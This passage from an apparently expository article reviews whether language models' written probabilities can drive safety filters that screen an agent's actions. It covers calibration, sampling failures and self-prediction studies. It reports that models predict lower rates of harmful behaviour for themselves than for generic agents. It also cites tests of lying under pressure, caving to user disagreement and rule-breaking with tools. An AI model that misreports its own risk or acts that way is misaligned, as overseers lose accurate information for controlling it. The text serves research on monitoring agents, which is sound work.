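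Token probabilities taken from inside the list would not solve the problem. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In the list, "delete the whole folder" comes after three other actions and an instruction to produce a fourth, neither of which is in the context of the agent that has to act.

### Four ways to ask

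Prompts for verbalised probabilities take four main forms:

| Form | Schematic prompt | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence | "The agent plans to archive the old files. How likely is this to be right, from 0 to 1?" | 0.70 |
| Top-k guesses | "Give the 3 best actions, each with the probability that it is right." | Archive 0.70, ask 0.50, delete duplicates 0.20 |
| Full distribution | "How likely are the staff to take each of these 4 actions? The numbers must sum to 1." | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 |
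| List with "other" | "Give the staff's 3 most likely actions, then 'other' for everything else. The numbers must sum to 1." | 0.45, 0.25, 0.10, other 0.20 |

A single confidence estimate suits a filter that needs the probability that one proposed action is right, but single estimates tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. Jhang compared them with a method that asks the model for five estimates of the same probability, each with a weight, and takes their weighted average. This method reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations it also made the estimate less responsive to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. Jhang had no correct probabilities to compare the estimates with, so the experiment can't show which method was more accurate.

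With top-k guesses, the model chooses both the candidate actions and their confidences. Jhang notes, citing earlier research, that these confidences often sum to more than 1. Chances of being right can validly sum to more than 1, so software that rescales them to sum to 1 distorts them. The guesses in the table sum to 1.40, so dividing by the total turns archiving's 0.70 chance of being right into 0.50, which is neither a chance of being right nor the rate at which anyone archives files.

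A full distribution is suitable for representing how often each action is chosen, provided that the list covers every option. However, models tend to give every listed option some probability. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes tests in which models answered surveys in the role of people from various groups. When the models chose answers, they never picked 85 of the 206 options, but when they wrote probabilities, they gave every option more than zero. The design of this comparison favours probabilities, since a model can easily write a small number for each option. On one set of questions, the probabilities were substantially less accurate despite covering every option. In an action filter, a dangerous action can therefore get a few per cent merely because somebody listed it.

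An "other" entry holds the probability of everything the model has not listed. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system that predicts how people will respond to an agent's action, such as an offer in a negotiation. The system lists a few possible responses with their probabilities, and an optional last entry holds the rest. If 50 simulated buyers produced 24 acceptances, 13 counteroffers, 8 refusals and 5 miscellaneous replies, the target probabilities would be 0.48, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.10. Pham and colleagues trained the model on such frequencies, which ties its probabilities to observed rates in a way that prompting alone does not.

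If every prediction was invalid, the agent in their system chose an action without using predictions. This is sensible when the predictions are only advice, but a safety filter with the same rule would allow every action whenever the model's reply was malformed.

### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues developed Verbalized Sampling to make models' output more diverse. The prompt asks a model for several responses with a probability beside each. They wanted to reduce mode collapse, in which a model that has had further training keeps giving the same few typical responses. They attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of the people who rate responses during training to prefer familiar text.

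To test for this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the response more helpful if it had a higher likelihood under a base model. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the reward that a response y earns in training as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

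Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model's distribution, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Training maximises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. Among responses that are equally useful, the result is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

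Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, so that γ is 4, and the base model gives three equally good actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising these to the fourth power and normalising gives 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007. The model would then choose the third action in fewer than one run in a thousand, down from one in ten.

A model that has collapsed in this way gives the most typical reply to any request. When asked for a joke about coffee, it gives the most typical one. Zhang and colleagues argue that when it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a distribution that can approximate the one the base model learned. In their standard prompt, they ask for five responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and tell the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they ask for responses from the tails, each with a probability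 below 0.10.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time did. It also brought simulated die rolls closer to those of a fair die. When asked directly for a roll, models often repeated the same number. Their average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fair die, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.926. Asking for a plain list reduced the divergence to 0.058, and Verbalized Sampling reduced it to 0.027. These results concern which responses appear in the lists and don't show whether the probabilities beside them are right.

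Zhang and colleagues check the probabilities in an appendix. They asked models for all the answers to "Name a US state", with a probability for each, and averaged the numbers over ten trials. They then compared the averages with how often the states' names occur in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state the same weight. According to Jhang, the appendix correlates stated probabilities with corpus frequency on closed sets of answers, including countries and programming languages. Jhang notes that how often an answer occurs is different from the probability that an event happens.

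Agreement with web text does little to support using the stated probabilities as action likelihoods. When Zhang and colleagues asked for one state at a time, the same models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas, so the stated probabilities matched the corpus but not the models' own choices. The experiment also averaged over ten trials, which hides the variation between calls, and a filter usually gets only one call. Unlike US states, the actions available on a shared drive have no complete list whose frequencies can be counted. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task.

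Later comparisons also cast doubt on whether Verbalized Sampling gives more diverse answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the range of valid answers a model's output covered. It found Verbalized Sampling similar to, if not worse than, a plain request to list all answers. On questions with a fixed set of answers, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the set with the plain prompt and 84.3% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%.

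In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that plain lists often worked better than every earlier method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling, with newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their results may differ from the original ones because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 responses per prompt, compared with roughly 8 to 32 in earlier work. A developer who only wants a broad set of candidate actions therefore has little reason to ask for probabilities.

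### Rounding, order and omitted mass

Models tend to write round numbers. Jhang cites earlier research in which most stated confidences were multiples of 5 and lay between 80% and 100%. A model that writes only multiples of 0.05 can't express the office staff's rate of 0.001 for deleting the whole folder. It has to write 0 or 0.05, so rounding alone could produce the fiftyfold error in the shared-drive example.

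Rounding also leaves few usable thresholds for filtering out low-confidence predictions. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports a case in which rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between. The paper proposes weighting the possible digits by their token probabilities, which would turn the "05", "01" and "10" of the earlier example into 0.048. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and rejection, but a developer who has the token probabilities it requires could often score the actions directly.

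The order of the list matters because each entry the model writes depends on the earlier ones. If the numbers must sum to 1 and the first three are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, only 0.05 remains for the fourth action, even if it could have received 0.25 in second place. The earlier entries also affect which actions appear at all. Geng and colleagues note that a list lets the model avoid repeating itself, which is good for variety but means that an action may appear only because the likelier ones were already listed. Liu and colleagues scored answers by position and found that quality falls in the later entries of long lists.

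Having an agent pick from its own list adds another distortion. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to choose at random from options it had listed, its choices clustered on the middle of the list. On open-ended chat, the results were about half as diverse as when software made the random choice. Developers can reduce the effect of order on the probabilities by collecting the actions in one call, shuffling them, and asking for their probabilities in a second call.

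Omitted mass is the probability of the actions that the model did not list. Suppose the staff's real rates for the four listed actions sum to 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 belongs to actions such as buying more storage. Renormalising divides every entry by 0.80, which inflates it by a quarter:

| Action | Real rate | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ask the owner | 0.24 | 0.30 |
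| Delete duplicates | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Delete the whole folder | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Not listed | 0.20 | 0 |

Renormalising preserves the ranking of the listed actions and the ratios between their probabilities, so it doesn't affect a filter that only picks the top action. But a filter with a likelihood floor of 0.05 blocks deleting the folder at its real rate and allows it after renormalising. The inflation can be much worse with the version of Verbalized Sampling that keeps each probability below 0.10. Five such responses have a total probability below 0.5, so renormalising more than doubles each number.

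If the prompt requires the probabilities to sum to 1, the model may inflate those of the listed actions to reach that total. The developer then sees four numbers that sum to 1 and cannot tell that anything is missing. An "other" entry of 0.20 would reveal the gap, though the model wrote that number too, and it may be wrong. The filter also needs a rule for actions missing from the list. If the agent proposes buying storage, which is not listed, a filter that treats the missing probability as zero would block a reasonable action. A filter that ignores missing probabilities would let through any dangerous action the model failed to list.

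Changing k, the number of candidates, changes the list and can change the probabilities. If the probabilities must add up to a fixed total, expanding the list from three actions to ten lowers the combined probability of the first three, even if behaviour has not changed. Zhang and colleagues varied k from 1 to 20 in a poetry task and found that larger values generally gave more diverse but lower-quality responses. They did not test whether k affected the accuracy of the probabilities.

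The wording of the request affects the results less predictably. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions of the number the model is asked to write, including a plain probability, a percentage and the sum of the negative log probabilities of the response's tokens. No definition was clearly best for diversity or quality across models and tasks.

The wording of the evidence can also affect the probabilities a model writes. Jhang gave models the same new fact either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said". In 13 of 15 configurations, the estimate moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in the expected direction with the second wording. An agent that reads about the shared drive in a colleague's email may therefore write different probabilities from one that gets the same information in its instructions. Discounting hearsay can be reasonable, but a threshold that a developer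 sets with one wording may not work with the other.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the source of the written numbers in a model's activations, the thousands of values that each layer computes as it processes text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks. They fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

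One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has usable information about its accuracy but largely doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

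Adding a vector to the activations also changed the model's stated confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics questions, the average was 45% without intervention, 18% with the strongest downward push and 86% with the strongest upward push. The questions were the same throughout, so stated confidence can change a lot without any change in the problem.

The near-right angle is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two quantities can lie along perpendicular directions and still be correlated, as height and weight are when plotted on the two axes of a chart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar instead found the directions by subtracting average activations, the similarity reached 0.26 in the same model. They also cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models store a confidence signal near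 the answer and retrieve it later, which suggests that a model doesn't simply make up the number as it writes it.

The similarity of 0.26 came from prompts that asked only for the model's confidence. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were largely opposite. A prompt that asks for actions and probabilities together resembles the second case, which is a reason to try asking for the probabilities in a separate call. But the models were small, and the tasks were questions with known answers. Both signals concern whether an answer is correct, and Miao and Ungar did not look for a signal that tracks how often a model takes an action.

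## Whether the stated numbers match what the model or people do

The probabilities a model writes beside a list of actions can be close to how often people take each action but not to how often the model does. In a hypothetical extension of the shared-drive example, a developer runs the agent 100 times on the same request. It archives the old files in 98 runs and asks the owner in the other two.

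| Action | Office staff | Agent's sampled frequency | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Ask the owner | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Delete duplicates | 0.099 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Delete the whole folder | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 |

The written numbers are a poor forecast of what the agent does, with a total variation distance of 0.48. They are a decent estimate of what the staff do, with a distance of 0.10, compared with 0.38 for the agent's own frequencies. Researchers have found a similar pattern in real models, though mostly with survey questions rather than actions.

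### Sampling from a distribution and describing it

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models can follow a distribution stated in the prompt. One prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Over 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, the model answered A every time. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it answered B every time, so the prompt determined which answer the model gave but not how often. Another prompt asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. The model avoided the excluded numbers but answered 1 in all 200 calls.

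The same model could state the distributions accurately. Across five tasks of this kind, the mean total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it returned the probabilities as JSON in a single call and software drew 200 answers from them. The stated probabilities were probably exact or very close, since 200 draws from the exact target distribution would still differ from it by about 0.04 on average.

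No temperature that OpenAI's interface allows would correct the sampling. In the 70/30 task, the logits of A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at a temperature of 1. Reducing that ratio to 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. Without the instruction to split the answers 70/30, the logits differed by only 6.5, so the instruction made the model's output more lopsided.

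Jang and colleagues found that better prompts helped little. They told the model about its bias, showed it 20 correctly distributed examples, and had it reason step by step, but the mean distance never fell below 0.43. One prompt gave the model a correct sampling procedure, which was to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and, in the 70/30 task, answer A if the number was below 0.7. The model picked only numbers between 0.23 and 0.65 in that task, so it always answered A.

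Asking for 20 answers in one call worked as well as asking for probabilities, with a mean distance of 0.03. But the answers were not independent draws. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails, and it wrote its lists in nearly the same order in every call. It was in effect describing the distribution with examples. When the researchers asked for only one answer, the failure returned in full.

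Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same gap to different degrees. Single answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, while lists of 20 never missed by more than 0.05. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 73 most often, but in only 11% of calls.

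These tasks may overstate how well models can describe a distribution, because the prompt contains the target and the model can copy 0.7 and 0.3 into its reply without estimating anything. The 0.7 also does not predict the model's behaviour, since the model answers A every time. The experiment does show that a model can write a correct distribution and still not act on it. Survey questions can test whether a model can estimate a distribution it has not been given.

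### The effect of instruction tuning

Much of the sampling failure appears during instruction tuning. Jang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of models from three open-weight families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The base models were already unreliable samplers, with mean distances of 0.19 to 0.20 from the target. The instruction-tuned versions had distances of 0.34 for Llama 3.1, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

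OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, shows the error building up:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Mean distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and was trained on trillions more tokens, but these were not instructions and answers. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

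The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none, which weakens the comparison between them. In a further experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They added varying amounts of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes most of the effect in these small models. It doesn't separate the contributions of the individual stages, since each OLMo-2 stage builds on the ones before. The researchers also could not test the base versions of the leading models, so there is no matched comparison at that size.

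Together with the narrowing that Li, Shi and colleagues found, this suggests that an instruction-tuned agent's token-level likelihoods understate how much people's behaviour varies, even when the agent's most likely action is also the one people most often take.

### Comparisons with people

Jang and colleagues tested a model's estimates of human answers on 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys. They simulated the surveys in the usual way, by having the model answer as 100 personas, each described in the prompt by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and then pooled the answers. They also asked the model, in one call per question and without personas, to write the distribution of the public's answers. With GPT-4o, the mean distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the written distribution.

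The pooled answers were poor largely because each persona was too predictable. The researchers repeated 100 pairings of persona and question 50 times each, and in 57 of them the model gave the same answer every time. Real people who share six demographic traits still disagree, but the model gave nearly all simulated people with the same traits one opinion. Choosing personas to match the actual respondents didn't help, leaving the distance at 0.48. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call reduced it to 0.36.

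Written distributions were also closer to the survey results in three small open-weight models, with distances of 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 0.53 for pooled answers. On 24 other questions with two to four options, written distributions were again closer, but by a smaller margin. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's written distributions did worst, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for pooled answers.

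This is stronger evidence than the 70/30 task because the prompt did not contain the answer. It is still a favourable test, since a model may have seen a lot of text about American public opinion during training. Jang and colleagues warn that accuracy may drop for populations outside the training data, and that nobody can check it in advance where there is no human data. Both warnings apply to the staff of a particular office.

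An earlier study had compared written distributions directly with token probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used questions about American politics and society, questions from international surveys, and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The models estimated how a given group, such as Democrats or women, had answered. They expressed their estimates as written percentages, as a sequence of 30 simulated answers, or through the token probabilities of the answer letters. The mean distances from the human answers were:

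| Model | Written percentages | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

The raw token probabilities scored worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. The written percentages scored better than this baseline in every model, though none came near a perfect match.

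The last column complicates the case against token probabilities. Rescaling spreads the probability more evenly, as raising the temperature does. It removed most or nearly all of the disadvantage for the two OpenAI models, so their token probabilities contained much of the information about people but were too concentrated. Rescaling barely helped Llama 3 70B. A developer with token probabilities and some human data for choosing the temperature could try rescaling before rejecting them.

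Two details of the design make the written percentages look somewhat better than they would in an agent. The averages include prompts that showed the group's real answers to the five most similar questions, which a developer may not have. Even 30 answers drawn from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115, so the simulated answers did worse partly because the sample was small.

Both studies concern opinions. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also covers behaviour, using thousands of people's moves in economic games and their answers to a personality survey. It tested 20 models, mostly by having them predict individuals' responses and then pooling the predictions. Among the models that did best overall, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of the human responses. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human average but had the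 narrowest spread, at 53%. Centaur-70B, a model further trained on psychology experiments, reached 93%.

Some of this narrowing would occur even with ideal predictions. If 60 out of 100 similar people would accept an offer, the best guess for each person is "accept", and pooling the guesses gives 100%. A developer who wants the rate for a group should therefore ask about the group. Huang and colleagues did not compare pooled predictions with written distributions, so their benchmark does not show whether the advantage of written numbers in surveys extends to games, let alone to an office assistant's actions.

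### Predicting the model's own choices

The survey experiments also allow a comparison between a model's written distributions and its own answers. For Qwen3-8B, the written distributions were about twice as close to the human results (mean distance 0.24) as to the pooled answers that the same model gave as personas (0.51). For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between the written distributions and the model's own answers was 0.56.

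Llama 3.3 70B shows an even wider gap in the flight choices from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. In 300 calls, the model picked Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Chicago's Midway the rest. Yet it wrote probabilities for about 35 destinations, and in the distributions it wrote for different travellers, the top destination held only about 17% on average. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 hardly changed the choices. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the choices and the written distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.64 at the low temperature and 0.61 at the high one.

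The prompt asked about a traveller's preferences, so the written numbers may have described travellers reasonably well, but the study had no data on real travellers to compare them with. Agreement between models would have been weak evidence that the numbers were accurate. However, across 20 traveller profiles, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama gave the same top destination only 30% of the time, so at least one of them must often have been wrong.

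In these experiments, the prompts asked about people. A fairer test of self-prediction asks the model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, did this with nine behavioural tests covering matters such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each test measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under many conditions. One test, for example, recorded how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user disagreed, separately for each academic subject. The researchers then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour:

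| What the model received | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Giving models more information improved their predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. When models received a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, while a separate model that read the same record reached 0.28. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 and used nothing the model wrote.

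Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than that of other models. With the exact questions in the prompt, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. They appear to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, and very little about the particular model. In some tests there was little model-specific behaviour to predict, because models mostly struggled with the same subjects. But models differed widely in the tests of rule-breaking with tools, and the predictions did poorly there too.

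The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent when they had only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. An agent that writes 0.01 as its own probability of deleting a folder may therefore be understating it, and asking what "a capable AI agent" would do is an easy way to reduce the bias.

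Stronger models did not clearly do better. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models, though the 95% interval (−0.12 to 0.17) does not rule out a modest improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the trained models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

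Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a reply before writing it, and recognising which of several similar prompts had produced a reply. Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Naphade and colleagues' test with ethical dilemmas is the closest to an action filter. They measured how often a model chose each of two actions over ten runs with reasoning. They then switched reasoning off and had the model both forecast what it would end up choosing and answer the dilemma directly. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer than its direct answers to the choices it made after reasoning. For some models, OpenAI provides token probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and those probabilities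 correspond to the direct answers. A forecast may therefore be a better guide to what the agent does when it reasons, although the researchers averaged forecasts over ten runs, and a single reply would be noisier.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about a response to one specific prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may compute what it needs to predict a single response while processing that prompt, but that no single computation contains its rate over many prompts. The advantage that Naphade and colleagues found might also shrink against Blandfort and Pawar's tougher comparisons, which include the question about AI agents in general. On present evidence, a developer who wants a self-prediction should give the model the exact situation the agent faces and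 check the answers against repeated runs.

### Stated beliefs and decisions

A model that predicts its own rates badly may still act in line with the probabilities it states about the world. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in nine models with 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and how a social-science experiment turned out. For each case, they collected 16 separate responses, some stating a probability and others making a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

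They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each case one hidden number between 0 and 1. They inferred this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single written probability achieved over 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models responded less consistently, and their written probabilities summarised their responses less well.

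The stronger models also followed decision rules more closely. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice as a probability threshold, a bet, or a trade-off between two kinds of error. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when it was described another way. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they illustrate, these differences largely disappeared.

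Even when a model acts consistently with its stated belief, the probability it gives for that belief is not the likelihood of the action. Suppose a model is instructed to screen anyone whose probability of kidney disease is above 0.20. If it follows the rule, it will screen a patient in nearly every run when it states a probability of 0.25, and almost never when it states 0.15. The stated belief predicts the action very well, but the action's frequency is close to 1 or 0, not 0.25 or 0.15. This gap can widen as models become more consistent.

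In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of whether a written probability contains all the information a model uses in a decision. They gave models medical cases and asked in one call for the probability of a condition, and in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If a model writes 0.30 for two groups of patients but diagnoses only one, and that group turns out to have the condition more often, then the model's decisions contain information missing from the written probability.

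Adding the decision to the written probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition in all 16 combinations of four model versions and four medical tasks. The reduction averaged 15% for Llama 4 Scout and was about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1. In nine of the combinations, the models' choices clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the written probability rose. Six others were compatible with such a shift, and one went against it.

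Some of the information may be missing because the probability and the decision came from separate calls. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability several times after each. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. In the grid-navigation study, the reasoning likewise largely determined the moves. Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions better from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning. A filter that asks for a probability in a fresh call may therefore get a number based on different reasoning from that behind the proposed action. Asking after the agent's own reasoning avoids this, but the number then describes that run and not the agent's behaviour across runs.

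### What this means for a filter

A model's verbalised probabilities can describe its own policy poorly and still estimate human behaviour better than its token probabilities do. If a filter's reference policy is what people do, the developer should ask the model about those people, and has good reason to prefer its verbalised probabilities to the agent's raw token probabilities or sampled frequencies. If the reference policy is a trusted model, the developer should sample that model's actions, because its verbalised probabilities may describe people or AI assistants in general. For the same reason, the developer should sample the agent's actions to estimate how often it will do something dangerous.

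The probabilities that models state for people's behaviour are still too rough for some filters. GPT-4o had a total variation distance of 0.22 on the surveys, which means that for a typical question, its stated probability for some set of answers was off by 22 percentage points. An error that large may not matter when a filter picks the most common action, but it can easily move an action's stated probability above or below a minimum of 0.05.

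The smallest probabilities are also the least stable. In the airport study, Llama 3.3 70B listed 19 destinations in its first distribution for flights from Indianapolis and 32 across 20 distributions. Between calls, the relative probabilities of destinations outside the top five varied more than twice as much as those of destinations within it. Surveys with five options provide little information about such rare choices, but a filter meant to stop an agent from deleting a folder depends on their probabilities.

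## Whether the stated numbers match how often the model is right

A filter that sends doubtful actions to a person needs an estimate of how likely each action is to be right. Researchers have tested models' estimates of their own correctness mostly on questions with known answers, and more recently on agent tasks. The probabilities that models state are usually too high. Whether they are at least higher for right answers and actions than for wrong ones depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

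### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two models each propose 100 actions, and each gets 90 right. Model A writes 0.90 beside every action. Model B writes 0.99 beside the 90 right actions and 0.80 beside the ten wrong ones. A person has time to check ten actions from each model, and the filter sends them the ten with the lowest numbers, choosing at random among ties.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Errors caught in ten checks |
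|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 1 on average |
| B | 0.09 | 1.00 | 10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the person choose which actions to check. Model B is badly overconfident about its wrong actions, yet the person catches every error. A filter that passes every action above 0.75 would let all ten of Model B's errors through. A developer with some labelled cases could fix this by raising the threshold to 0.90.

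A score tested on coding agents behaved much like Model A. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected 900 attempts by agents to fix real software bugs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. Of these attempts, 73% succeeded. Many agents run on models whose token probabilities aren't available, so the researchers used a different model, Qwen-3.8 27B, to compute the average per-token likelihood of each agent's final action. This score had an ECE of only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The scores averaged 0.69 and mostly lay near the overall success rate, whether or not the attempt had succeeded. When Qwen instead read each attempt and stated its confidence, the ECE was worse, at 0.18, but the AUROC rose to 0.66.

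### The early comparisons

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether written confidence is better calibrated than other signals. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, with questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. Written confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities", often halving the ECE. On the science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 for the conditional probabilities, 0.201 when it wrote one guess with a probability, and 0.056 when it wrote four guesses with a probability for each. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the model consider alternatives.

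Tian and colleagues compared the stated numbers with sampled frequencies because most of the models didn't reveal their token probabilities. They asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the conditional probability. The result therefore doesn't show that stated numbers are better calibrated than token probabilities. The advantage of stated numbers also varied by model. Claude 1's single written guesses were worse calibrated than its sampled frequencies on two of the three sets of questions.

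*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports less favourable results for written confidence. Across the five models tested, stated confidence clustered at round numbers above 80%, the pattern Jhang cites, while accuracy was much lower. Agreement among several sampled answers was better than written confidence at identifying wrong answers. Tian and colleagues had found nearly the same measure to be poorly calibrated, but the findings are compatible because a measure can rank answers well and still be too high or too low overall. Xiong and colleagues also found that methods with access to a model's internal probabilities ranked answers only somewhat better than written confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison.

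When a model's stated confidences cluster, they rank answers poorly, because answers with the same confidence can't be put in order. In an extreme case from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, a small model, stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its trivia answers, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its first output token. The model's token probabilities therefore contained information about its errors that was mostly missing from its stated confidence.

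### The same answers under different prompts

The result of comparing written and token-level confidence can change even when the answers stay the same. Kim and Kang tested this with five open-weight, instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which made 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. In a single reply, the model wrote a short guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then kept the guess, the written probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text in front of the guess when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

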